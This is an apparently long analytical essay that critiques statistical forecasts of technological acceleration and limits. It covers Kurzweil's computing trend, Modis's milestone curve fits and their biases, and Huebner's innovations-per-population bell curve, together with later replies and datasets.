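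Still, computing became vastly cheaper after 2005, and a forecast that prices would soon level off would have been less accurate than Kurzweil's. The hardware has also passed the lower of his brain estimates, 10¹⁴. He expected molecular computing to replace the integrated circuit, his fifth technology, by 2020, but the chips in Epoch AI's data are still integrated circuits. Whether a new S-curve will follow this one has therefore not yet been tested.

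### The "criticism from Malthus"

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential growth must run out of resources, and named it after Malthus. His example was rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they reached the limits of their food and space. He replied that technology instead draws on the growing power of its own tools and the variety of ideas and market conditions around it, and that these resources are "relatively unbounded".

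Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but puts the limits far beyond the singularity. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Approaching that figure would mean converting the computer's whole mass into energy, which Kurzweil notes is essentially a thermonuclear explosion. He therefore also considers a cool computer that avoids erasing information, because erasing it produces heat. It could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, a capacity he expects $1,000 to buy by 2080, 35 years after his predicted singularity.

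This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that physics alone rules out a singularity by 2045, but it does not show that engineers will get anywhere near the physical limit. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, although the speed of light is about a million times higher. Costs and engineering difficulties can stop a trend long before the laws of physics do, and Kurzweil again answers that the next S-curve will overcome them.

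### Computing data and lists of events

The dates of 2029 and 2045 rest on the computing chart and the estimates and assumptions added to it. Kurzweil's larger claim, that every evolutionary process accelerates, rests on much weaker evidence. He says evolution increases "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose, but he admits order is hard to quantify and would need a separate measure for each purpose.

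Kurzweil plots key events from fifteen lists by different thinkers and reference works, running from the Big Bang to the internet, and the intervals between events shrink towards the present. He also compares how quickly people adopted inventions. The telephone took about half a century to reach significant use, and the mobile phone took a decade. From these comparisons he concludes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, far more slowly than computing power per dollar.

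Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress depends on the rate of progress doubling every ten years. With a fixed doubling time, the total is closer to 15,000 years, but he believed the doubling time was also shrinking. Nobody can check his figure, because progress has no agreed unit.

Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date does not depend on the lists of events. But they are his main reason for treating a century of computer prices as part of a law that began with the first cells, and so for expecting the trend to outlast the technologies behind it. He took much of this material from Modis, who had collected the lists and drawn the opposite conclusion from them.

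## Modis's milestones and the logistic fit of 2002

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) used the lists to ask whether a single law has governed change since the Big Bang. Under an exponential law, change will soon come faster than people can notice it, whereas under a logistic law the rate of change must eventually fall. He fitted both curves to the same events and concluded that the rate had peaked around 1990.

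### Thirteen lists and 28 milestones

Modis's first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had drawn up. He found timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, as well as the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, and Modis supplied the dates. He left out Boyer's last two entries, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear, because they lay in the future. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because the other twelve had almost nothing on the twentieth century.

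The lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that get longer further back in time, chosen so that each held one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster gave the date of one "canonical milestone". *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives the dates of all 28 milestones in years before 2000. The most recent are the Renaissance (539 years), the Industrial Revolution (223), modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (100), DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy (50), and the internet with the sequencing of the human genome (5).

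### Complexity as the reciprocal of a gap

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added, but he accepted that nobody has a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it. He got round this by defining importance:

importance = change in complexity × time until the next milestone

His reasoning was that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, or if the world then goes longer without another change of that size. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the gap before the next milestone, the change in complexity is:

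ΔC = I / ΔT

Only ΔT comes from the data. The value of I is 1 in the units of his forecasts, so a complexity change of 0.0265 is 1 divided by 38 years. His complexity values therefore contain no information beyond the dates of the listed events, and his fits describe how the spacing of those events has changed.

The definition also makes an event's complexity depend on what happens after it. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He notes that this early arrival raises the complexity assigned to the internet milestone of the 1990s.

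### Two curves through 27 points

The last milestone has no complexity value until the next one arrives, which leaves 27 points. Modis plotted them against the milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date, because recent milestones are so crowded that neither curve could follow them against time. With n as the milestone number, the exponential fit was:

ΔC = e^(0.7554n − 23.749)

For the logistic he fitted the slope of the S-curve, which is bell-shaped, because each point is an addition to complexity and not a running total:

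ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

Here M is the ceiling on total complexity, n₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The fit gave M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and n₀ = 27.89, which puts the midpoint at about 1990.

Modis compared the fits using chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the points and the curve after each distance is divided by the point's estimated error. A lower value means a closer fit. The exponential scored 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom (27 points less two fitted constants), and the logistic scored 20.2 with 24. He turned these into confidence levels of 30% and 70%, neither of which is low enough to reject the curve. The 30% means that if the exponential were true and the error estimates were right, chance would produce a fit at least this poor 30% of the time, not that the exponential has a 30% chance of being true.

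A direct comparison of the exponential and logistic fits is more favorable to the logistic. Its one extra constant lowers chi-square by 8.1, a drop that would occur by chance alone less than once in 200 times. But this calculation assumes that the error estimates are correct, and Modis warned that they left out several sources of uncertainty, including the assumption that the milestones are equally important.

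The curves give very different futures:

| New milestone | Exponential: gap before it (years) | Date | Logistic: gap before it (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13.4 | 2013 | 38 | 2038 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 2020 | 45 | 2083 |
| 31 | 3.0 | 2023 | 69 | 2152 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 2024 | 124 | 2276 |

These dates count from 2000, as Modis did in 2002 when he gave 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the next three logistic milestones. But the first gap should start at milestone 28, which he dated to 1995. He corrected this in 2012, moving the next two logistic milestones to 2033 and 2078 and the next two exponential ones to 2009 and 2015. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis cited the absence of the milestones predicted by the exponential as support for his logistic.

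### The exponential that was a hyperbola

In the exponential fit each gap is e^(−0.7554), or 0.47, times the one before, so the future gaps form a geometric series with a finite sum:

13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + … = 13.4 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 25 years

Infinitely many milestones would have to happen within 25 years. Modis remarked that people still alive in 2026 would therefore have witnessed all the change that can ever take place. Counting from 1995, the number of milestones would become infinite in about 2020. In 2012 he accepted that the method was so crude that the date could be wrong by more than 20 years.

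Modis's exponential reaches infinity because each step along its horizontal axis is a milestone, and the milestones take less and less time. Converting to calendar time shows what both curves really are. Let S be the total complexity so far. Each milestone adds ΔC, and milestones arrive at a rate of 1/ΔT a year, which with I = 1 is also ΔC. If we smooth out the steps, the growth of S per year is:

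S′ = (ΔC)²

- On the exponential, ΔC = αS, so S′ = α²·S².
- On the logistic, ΔC = αS(1 − S/M), so S′ = α²·S²·(1 − S/M)².

The formula for the exponential is the simple hyperbola. The logistic also rises like a hyperbola at first, then levels off as S approaches M. LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* proposes an equation of the logistic's form as a new way to combine accelerating returns with a limit. Modis's S-curve already had that form once its horizontal axis was converted to years.

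In 2002, Modis was therefore choosing between a singularity around 2020 and a hyperbola with a ceiling. He did not test growth at a constant percentage rate per year, so his rejection of the "exponential" is not evidence against it.

Modis also made a common-sense argument for the logistic. He pointed out that if the hyperbola continued toward infinity, world-changing events would be arriving five days apart within about 25 years. This is a good reason to think the hyperbola must fail before its singular date. But it doesn't show that the hyperbola had failed by 1990, or that the pace of change would then decline symmetrically instead of holding steady.

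### How much depends on the last gap

The evidence for a peak around 1990 has to come from the end of the series, because the two curves are almost the same shape before that. Putting the fitted constants back into the formulas gives the gaps that each curve implies, which we can compare with the gaps between the canonical dates:

| Gap after milestone | Canonical dates (years) | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
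|---|---|---|---|
| 24, Renaissance | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| 25, Industrial Revolution | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| 26, modern physics | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27, DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 29 | 42 |

The exponential fits the first two gaps better, the two curves fit the third equally well, and the logistic fits the last much better. Modis later wrote that both describe the data comparably well except for the most recent point.

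That point is the 45-year gap from 1950 to 1995. Both dates come from Modis's own list, since none of the other twelve lists has an entry at either date. He also chose their errors. For most milestones he used the spread of dates within the cluster, but a single-entry cluster has no spread, so he "arbitrarily" gave it the average error. A point's contribution to chi-square is inversely proportional to the square of its error. If the whole difference of 8.1 came from the last gap, doubling the error there would cut the difference to about 2, which chance would produce roughly one time in six.

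The choice of event matters as much. If someone compiling the list had picked the personal computer, around 1980, as the milestone after the transistor, the gap would have been 30 years, almost exactly what the exponential requires.

The assumption that milestones are equally important is especially weak here. Modis defended it by saying that the most important milestones must be comparable in importance. But milestone 27 combines nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Under his rules, when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. If this cluster was 1.6 times as important as the average milestone, its complexity change was 1.6/45, or 0.035, which puts it on the exponential curve. Nobody can say whether 1.6 is too high, because Modis had no measure of importance apart from the one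 he assumed.

A pause in the shrinking of the gaps was also nothing new. The last gap was 90% as long as the one before it, but the canonical dates contain three earlier pairs of nearly equal gaps:

| Two nearly equal gaps (years) | Next gap (years) |
|---|---|
| 80 million, then 75 million | 26.5 million |
| 11.9 million, then 11.5 million | 2.9 million |
| 997, then 901 | 316 |

Each time, the next gap was about a third of the length or less, so an observer who treated any of these pauses as the peak would have been wrong. Modis noticed that the rate of change rose in steps, and he drew seven small S-curves over the series, though only as a guide to the eye because there were too few points to fit. He estimated that the latest step, which he called "Scientific", was already 90% complete a hundred years ago. He expected the next step to lead downward, although each of the first six had been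 followed by a step upward. This pattern fits Kurzweil's succession of S-curves at least as well as it fits a final peak.

### Lists that lean on one another

The thirteen lists are weaker evidence for shared turning points because they were not all compiled independently. Modis wrote in 2012 that his own list and another that he had dated himself were both "heavily biased" by the other twelve timelines. He also gave the total number of lists as fifteen in one passage and thirteen in another. Some of the other lists came from weak sources, including a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the internet.

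The lists also differ in purpose. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. One list consists entirely of fourteen species of humans and their relatives, from *Ardipithecus ramidus* to *Homo sapiens*, and two more cover only primate and human evolution. These lists add many dates to the last few million years because of their compilers' specialities. Modis tried to correct for uneven coverage by scaling the lists so that each contributed the same total complexity over the same period. This adjusts for how many events a specialist includes, but not for how much less important the emergence of *Australopithecus anamensis* is than the origin of life.

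Sagan's Cosmic Calendar shows how the format of a list can determine the spacing of its entries. Its entries for the past 5,000 years, from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present, are roughly 500 years apart. One second of the calendar represents about 475 years, so Sagan was filling in one entry per second. Modis complained that Sagan seemed to be driven by the structure of his time buckets.

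Modis's own buckets raise a similar worry. If each bucket covers an age range a fixed number of times as long as the next and supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by a fairly constant factor whatever the milestones are. Modis answered that his choice was not arbitrary, because he had plotted the 302 dates on many ordinary linear graphs and seen the clusters there before choosing the buckets. This partly answers the worry, since dates spread evenly over 15 billion years would have left nearly all the recent buckets empty, so the crowding must already have been in the lists. But the clusters are not distinct enough for everyone to count 28 of them, and grouping the dates smooths out irregularities that might have counted against both curves.

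Measuring time backwards from the present adds a further bias. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out on his blog The Technium that any graph with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a singularity at time zero, and on such a graph time zero is always the present.

Modis thought he had found independent support when a referee told him about Richard Coren, who had listed 13 critical transitions in evolution. A logistic fit to Coren's events had its midpoint around 1860. Modis first called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, then conceded that such agreement must be fortuitous. The two dates hardly seem to agree, because after a peak in 1860 the gaps between milestones should have grown longer through the twentieth century, but in Modis's series they fell from 123 years to 50 and then 45.

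### Halfway through the universe

Modis also inferred from the same fit that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go, because his bell-shaped curve is symmetrical and about 15 billion years lie before its midpoint. He thought this did not really conflict with the expectation that the solar system will end in about 5 billion years, and the solar system can end long before the universe does.

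The inference fails because a logistic curve has no end. The gaps between milestones lengthen forever after the midpoint, and Modis obtained a lifespan only by assuming that the Big Bang must have a counterpart on the other side. His forecast therefore depends on which milestone comes first. Modis reports that leaving out the first two, the Big Bang and the formation of the Milky Way, would change the curves "only imperceptibly". But the series would then start 4 billion years ago, and the same reasoning would give about 4 billion more years instead of 15 billion.

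The milestones are also a poor sample of the universe, because nearly every event from the third one on happened on Earth. Modis acknowledged this but argued that the human point of view is, in a way, all that counts.

### The forgetting of distant events

The lists may be a better record of what people remember than of what happened. Modis raised this possibility at the end of his 2012 chapter, under the heading "Playing the Devil's Advocate", where he asked whether there might be no acceleration. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook, or even the internet, was.

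Modis argued that people are more aware of recent events than of distant ones, and that the further back they look, the fewer important events society remembers. This alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones. A singularity would then always seem to be approaching, in von Neumann's time or today, and this appearance would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year. Modis later recalled that he got this passage into the book despite the editor's "vehement objections".

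The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already given a fuller version of the objection in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. In his own series of milestones, each great turning point is half as far from 2040, the expected climax of the present era, as the one before it. Measured in lifetimes of 80 years, agriculture comes 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing 64, and the personal computer and the World Wide Web half a lifetime. Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the pattern because he was born in 1963, hoped to see the climax himself, and might have picked out patterns that suited his wishes and ignored others.

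He then proposed a way such a series could arise without any acceleration. Individuals and societies might give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space in history books as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. Remembered events would then cluster towards the present.

Modis's dates follow this rule quite well. Between the Big Bang and 1995, each milestone is on average about 2.2 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before it. If people remembered one milestone from each stretch, they would produce much the same series, and its singularity would fall near the date when they compiled the lists.

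Schmidhuber illustrated the danger with an imaginary historian in 1525, who could look back on Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, they would have totaled 96 years, and history would have converged around 1540.

The canonical list compresses that series in hindsight. Modis puts printing, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into a single milestone. If historians in 2500 compress our recent past in the same way, they may combine modern physics, the transistor and the internet into one milestone, and the crowding around 2000 will disappear from their lists.

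Modis has since replied to his own objection. He thinks the few most important events should remain important over the 700,000 years his newer series covers. He adds that the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance on, heavily influence his forecasts, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten any major event over so short a period. He also does not expect to have missed a recent milestone, because people recognised the importance of the internet and AI at once.

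The argument from a short period also weakens his case. If the forecasts depend mainly on a few events since the Renaissance, the long earlier record does little to support them, and the claim to have found a law that has held since the Big Bang is much weaker. Five centuries were also evidently long enough for turning points that looked separate in 1525 to merge into one.

Forgetting probably can't explain all of the crowding. Archaeologists have found stone tools spanning more than two million years, with no sign of a lost equivalent of writing or the steam engine, so some of the acceleration is real. But forgetting could easily account for the regularity of the curve, which both extrapolations depend on. Comparing lists compiled in different centuries could separate the two explanations. Old and new lists should point to roughly the same singular date if the acceleration happened as the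 milestones suggest, whereas later lists should give later dates if it comes from memory.

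## Huebner's count of innovations per person, and the replies to it

Modis's peak around 1990 rested largely on one gap between two milestones, and a different choice of milestone could have removed it. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) used a list of several thousand events, which is much less sensitive to any one entry, to calculate how many important innovations the world produced each year per billion people. He concluded that this rate had peaked in 1873 and was now falling rapidly.

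Huebner worked on navigation technology at the US Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, California, and did the study independently, without funding. According to Adler's *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), he had long been struck by how often promised advances failed to arrive on time, and he wondered whether technology had a limit. He had an economic limit in mind, and thought people would run out of inventions worth making long before they ran out of possible ones. Engineers could physically dig a canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, but nobody will do it because it would cost far more than it is worth.

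### Events per billion people

Huebner defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments in a year divided by world population. He took his events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Of its 8,583 events, he used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, counting from 1453.

Huebner accepted that the choice of events was subjective. To defend it, he imagined an economist with a historical list of important products but no prices. The economist could still learn something about the economy from the number of new products per person, provided the compiler had applied the same standard throughout. Much of the later argument is about whether Bunch and Hellemans did so.

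Huebner expected the rate of innovations per person to rise exponentially if technology has no limit, or only a very distant one, because each invention gives people more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should rise at first, peak about halfway to the limit and then fall, tracing a bell curve. Under Kremer's assumption that twice as many people have twice as many ideas, the rate would stay constant.

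The rate, plotted by decade, rises unevenly from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth and then declines through the twentieth. It reaches an early peak in the second half of the seventeenth century, when Isaac Newton was working, and its highest point in the decade around 1845. Huebner noticed that the rate tended to drop during major wars, including both world wars, and to recover in peacetime. By the end of the series, the rate was about seven events per billion people a year, which Adler notes is the same as in 1600.

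### The modified bell curve

For a constant population, Huebner described the rate r in year t with a Gaussian, the usual bell curve:

r = (k/σ)·exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²)

Here μ is the year of the peak, σ sets the width and k sets the overall size. World population was growing, however, and he reasoned that more people would pass through the bell faster, making it taller and narrower. He therefore let the width shrink as population P rises, σ = C₁·P^(−C₂). Substituting this and renaming the constants gives his equation:

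r = k₁·P^k₂·exp(−k₃·[P^k₂·(t − μ)]²)

A least-squares fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003, with P in billions, gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. These constants imply a width σ of about 170 years for a population of one billion and 89 years for today's population of about 8.1 billion. The curve peaks in 1873, four decades after μ, because population growth was still raising it after its midpoint.

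The next table gives the equation's result for each of six years. The last column shows the number of events per year, which is the rate multiplied by the population.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people per year | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.40 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1900 | 1.625 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.12 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2005 | 6.45 | 5.2 | 34 |
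| 2024 | 8.10 | 2.8 | 23 |

Huebner forecast that in 2024 the rate would drop below three events per billion people, the highest rate he found for the Dark Ages. This forecast attracted most of the publicity, although he told Adler that he was certainly not predicting a return of the Dark Ages. Three events per billion people meant about one event a year when the world had fewer than 400 million people, but it means more than twenty with today's population.

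### Was the peak in 1873 or 1980?

In Huebner's equation, the rate of innovation per person falls by more than four-fifths between 1873 and 2024, while the number of events per year rises from 23 to 41 around 1980, then returns to 23. The peak in 1873 therefore depends on dividing by population. Without that division, the peak comes roughly ten years before the one Modis found in his milestones, which are also not divided by population.

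Huebner knew that the twentieth century had produced more innovations than the nineteenth. He considered the rate per person more informative because it shows how hard it is for an average person to develop something new. That difficulty is reasonable to study, but it is a different question from whether technical change is accelerating. Inventions spread, so the pace of change people experience depends on the world's total output of inventions. If that output doubles while the population triples, people experience more change even though the rate per person falls.

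The evidence is also much weaker for a fall in the total than for a fall in the rate. The equation gives 38 events for 1995, only 7% below the maximum, so most of the decline comes after the data end.

Dividing by world population can also hide large differences between countries. Suppose that half a billion people live in countries that do research and produce 40 events per billion people a year, while another billion live in countries that produce none. The world rate is 13.3. If the first group doubles and the second grows fivefold, while the rate in each group stays the same, the world produces 40 events a year instead of 20, but its rate halves to 6.7. World population roughly quadrupled in the twentieth century, as it does in this example, and much of the growth was in poor countries.

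Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a declining percentage of world population. If so, Huebner's rate could fall without any technological limit, and it could rise again if more of the world's people gained access to laboratories and universities. Huebner had already noted that a large part of the world's population lives in poor countries whose populations are growing quickly and which contribute little to technology. He used American patents partly to avoid this problem.

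Huebner divided the number of innovations by the world's population, but most of those people lived outside the countries where innovation was concentrated. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, find that over the past three centuries one or two countries at a time accounted for half of the world's innovations, with less than 10% of its population.

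### Why Huebner thought he had understated the decline

One of Huebner's two reasons for calling his estimate conservative was that population had grown more slowly than other denominators he might have used. World income per person rose from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000 (in year-2000 international dollars), a factor of 9.62, compared with 3.77 for population. Dividing innovations by income per person would therefore have made the decline 2.55 times as large.

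Huebner made a similar case for education. He lacked good worldwide figures, but in the United States, inflation-adjusted education spending per person rose by a factor of 6.12 between the 1949–50 and 2001–02 school years, while population rose by a factor of 1.90. By his count, innovations per person still fell, even though people had more schooling and more financial support than ever.

This argument is a weak defence of the 1873 peak, because any faster-growing denominator gives a steeper decline. The equation's yearly total grew by about 42% over the twentieth century, so dividing it by anything that grew more slowly would have shown a rise instead. The point about schooling is stronger, because education is an input to research, and growth in inputs does suggest that innovation became harder. But income and school budgets are crude measures of research effort, and economists have since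 divided progress by research effort itself.

The other reason was that many recent entries in the book are improvements to existing technologies. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner thought that the first mission demonstrated a new technology and that some people would regard the later ones as double counting. He expected that deleting all such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

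The shuttle flights alone make up about 4% of the events that the equation gives for those years, so they matter little by themselves. But Huebner's method depends on the compiler having applied one standard from 1453 to 2003, and the standard appears to have loosened for these flights. It might have tightened in other fields, such as software, where advances get less publicity. Huebner's correction would then be in the wrong direction.

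Huebner found a decline even though forgetting older events, the bias Modis and Schmidhuber raise, would exaggerate recent innovation. A bigger problem for him is that historians may not yet know which recent inventions matter. In *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology from 5500 BC*, Paradiso (2023) gives the example of the transistor, which was invented in 1947 but took many years to start replacing vacuum tubes. Buera and colleagues stop their list at 1999 to give innovations time to enter the record, whereas Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004. Slow recognition could lower his figures for the last few decades of the series, but hardly those for the first half of the twentieth century.

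### A bell curve always has a limit

To measure how close technology was to its limit, Huebner multiplied the rate by population and added up the events over all time, past and future. The level of technology in any year is the share of this total that has happened by then. He calculated that the world was at 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

The limit is in effect a number of entries in a book. If 7,198 events are about 85% of the total, the total is around 8,500, and about 1,300 events important enough to be listed remain for all of the future. Every event counts equally, so the invention of the aeroplane and a routine shuttle flight add the same amount to the level of technology.

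The equation guarantees a limit on the number of events whatever the data look like, because the area under a bell curve is finite. If the rate had still been rising in 2003, the best-fitting curve would have peaked in the future, and Huebner could have calculated a limit in the same way. A falling rate per person doesn't imply a limit. If the world produced 40 events every year forever while population kept growing, the rate per person would fall every year, but the total number of events would grow without end.

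Huebner compared the limited model with an unlimited one, but the comparison could not show which was right. He relied on the shape of the plotted rates, which resemble a bell curve more than a rising exponential, and gave no statistical measure of how well each model fitted. His comparison also did not include a flat rate or a slow decline with no limit.

Another problem is that Huebner's limit on innovation rises with population. If the population P is constant, the area under his curve is k₁·√(π/k₃), or about 6,400 events per billion people, regardless of P. One billion people would therefore have a limit of about 6,400 events, and two billion would have a limit of nearly 13,000. If most of the worthwhile inventions already exist, it is odd that doubling the number of people would double the number left to find. A larger market might make more inventions profitable, so that an economic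 limit would rise with population, but Huebner didn't argue this.

His comparison of the level of technology with an exponential is more revealing. He fitted an exponential to the limited curve for the years 1453 to 1873 and extended it forward:

level = 1.960 × 1.006963^(year − 1452), as a percentage of the limit

The exponential curve grows by 0.7% a year and doubles about once a century, far slower than Kurzweil's doubling of the rate of progress every ten years. For 2004 it gives 90%, while the limited curve gives 85%. So on Huebner's own definition, the level of technology was only about 6% below an exponential path 130 years after the supposed peak.

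Huebner argued that population growth had made up for the falling rate of innovation per person. He dated the noticeable divergence to the middle of the twentieth century, shortly before population growth peaked. This suggests a more modest forecast than an economic limit, namely that total innovation will slow if each person contributes less and the population stops growing fast enough to compensate. That forecast doesn't depend on a bell curve, and it agrees with the history of population growth. It would fail if something other than people started to produce innovations.

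Huebner himself wrote that the data might show a limit of the human brain instead of a limit of technology, since people now receive far more information than they can process. In that case, he suggested, a few inventions could raise the rate of innovation again, such as tools that filter and rank information, improvements to the brain, artificial intelligence, or a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence. If the brain is the limit, the decline he found does not count against Good's argument, which begins with a machine that does not have the limits of human brains. Huebner's data cannot show which limit caused the decline, because people made nearly all the innovations in his list.

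### American patents

Huebner checked the subjective list against US patents, which can be counted exactly. He divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population, from 1790 to 1999. This also dealt with the problem of poor countries, since the inventors and the population came from the same place. The rate peaked in 1916, 43 years after the peak in the world rate. He thought the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential, but noted a clear upswing in the 1990s.

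*Creative Accounting*, a short piece by Bailey (2005) in the magazine *Reason*, describes Huebner's series as peaking in 1915, halving by 1985 and climbing back to 75% of the peak by 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank that studies technological change, replied that with the latest data the figure was 95%. Bailey doesn't give the year of Smart's figure or say whether Smart, like Huebner, counted only patents granted to US residents. Including foreign inventors would raise the figure considerably, so 95% is weak evidence that the rate had nearly returned to its peak.

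The figures up to 1999 are enough to cast doubt on the bell curve. In 14 years Americans reversed half of the previous seventy years' decline, whereas Huebner's curve doesn't rise again after its peak. He could reply that the recovery reflects a change in patenting more than in inventing, but that would also weaken the evidence from the decline.

Patent counts are a poor measure of innovation over such a long period. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent laws changed a lot during the years Huebner studied, so a patent in 1990 did not necessarily require the same kind of invention as one in 1890. Buera and colleagues chose not to use patents for their long-run history, partly because legal standards and filing practices differ widely between countries.

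Patent counts also give trivial and important patents equal weight. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?*, from Northwestern University's business school, concludes that simply counting patents is not a valid way to measure innovation. The usual correction is to count how often later patents cite each one, but citation habits have also changed over the decades. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of patents instead. They counted a patent as important if it differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones, and they treated the highest scorers as breakthroughs. Tracking breakthroughs per person over time would be a better test of Huebner's claim than his raw count, although it would still leave out unpatented inventions.

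### The exchange in New Scientist

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" that had no basis as a measure of innovation. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Kurzweil's own lists of events, most of which were far shorter than Bunch and Hellemans's. If arbitrary lists make Huebner's decline meaningless, then the acceleration Kurzweil found in evolution is meaningless too, though this doesn't affect his chart of computer prices.

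Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation, and said that some of these had followed exponential trends and some had not. This is better than counting events, because each capability has a unit of measurement. But it doesn't produce a single answer, because someone must still decide how to weigh faster chips against airliners that fly no faster than before. Drexler also expected nanotechnology to break through Huebner's limit by allowing people to manufacture objects atom by atom on a desktop. He saw no physical or economic obstacle to this, only many years of research, though nobody has yet built such a machine.

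Smart accepted Huebner's findings but interpreted them differently. He thought innovation was moving into computing processes that people no longer notice. A modern car looks like a successor to older cars, but computers now do much of the work of designing it, managing its supply chain and running the factory. Smart also told Bailey that a historian may list the automobile once, although the technologies inside a Model T and a Toyota Prius have little in common.

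Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether people or machines produce an innovation. If the people who chronicle technology don't notice it, he said, "then it is probably a minor event."

Smart's argument is the stronger one. Huebner assumes that chroniclers notice what is important, but his own example of the shuttle shows that they also notice what is conspicuous. An improvement in factory-scheduling software may save more money than a shuttle launch costs, but it is less conspicuous because it isn't a public event with a date and a crew. However, Smart offered no measure of the hidden innovation, so his explanation could be used to defend a belief in acceleration against any count that showed a decline. Testing it would require finding the effects of the hidden innovations in something measurable, such as productivity.

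Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and major branches are fields like transportation and energy. He thought people had found most of those and were now filling in twigs and leaves. The comparison is clearer than the equation, but the list of innovations can't test it, because counting entries doesn't distinguish branches from twigs. An observer in 1850 would also have had trouble naming computing as a missing branch.

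Modis took a middle position, since his symmetrical logistic curve leaves as much change after the peak as before it. Huebner's curve is much more pessimistic. It implies that about three-quarters of all innovations, past and future, had already happened by around 1980, when the number per year peaked. The share is so high because population growth delays the peak in the yearly total until most of the bell curve is over. Both men inferred the future from the shape of the curve they had chosen.

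Smart expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080. Ilkka Tuomi, an innovation theorist at a research institute in Seville, was more doubtful about claims of exponential growth in general. He told Adler that such growth is very uncommon in the real world and usually ends when it starts to matter.

### Counting again with newer lists

Nobody appears to have continued the Bunch and Hellemans list past 2003 and recalculated Huebner's rate, so his forecasts for 2018 and 2024 have never been tested directly. Other researchers have made their own lists, which can at least be used to check his results for the twentieth century.

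The largest count is by Buera and colleagues, who did not set out to test Huebner. They used a language model to identify technological innovations in English Wikipedia's science and technology articles, and to record when and where someone first made each one work. This produced a list of 54,079 innovations up to 1999. They told the model to leave out historical events and ordinary new versions of a product, so that it would include the aeroplane but not the Boeing 747. This removes many of the minor improvements that Huebner suspected of hiding the true decline.

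The trends differ sharply between countries:

- In the United States, innovations per person have risen steadily for two centuries.
- In the United Kingdom, the rate was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution, then declined from the second one onward and stagnated.
- In Germany and France, it fell noticeably after the Second World War.

Huebner's description of the late nineteenth century as a golden age thus fits Britain fairly well but doesn't fit the United States, even though he gave Thomas Edison as his example of a great inventor from that age and used American patents as his supporting evidence.

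Buera and colleagues report a very large worldwide increase in innovations per person over the very long run. This alone doesn't contradict Huebner, whose curve also rises for four centuries. They also measured innovations over trailing periods of 50 or 100 years, which would blur or delay a turning point. Wikipedia may also cover recent technology more fully than older technology. They compared their figures with patents from 1970 to 1999 and found no bias towards English-speaking countries, but a comparison between countries cannot reveal a bias towards recent decades.

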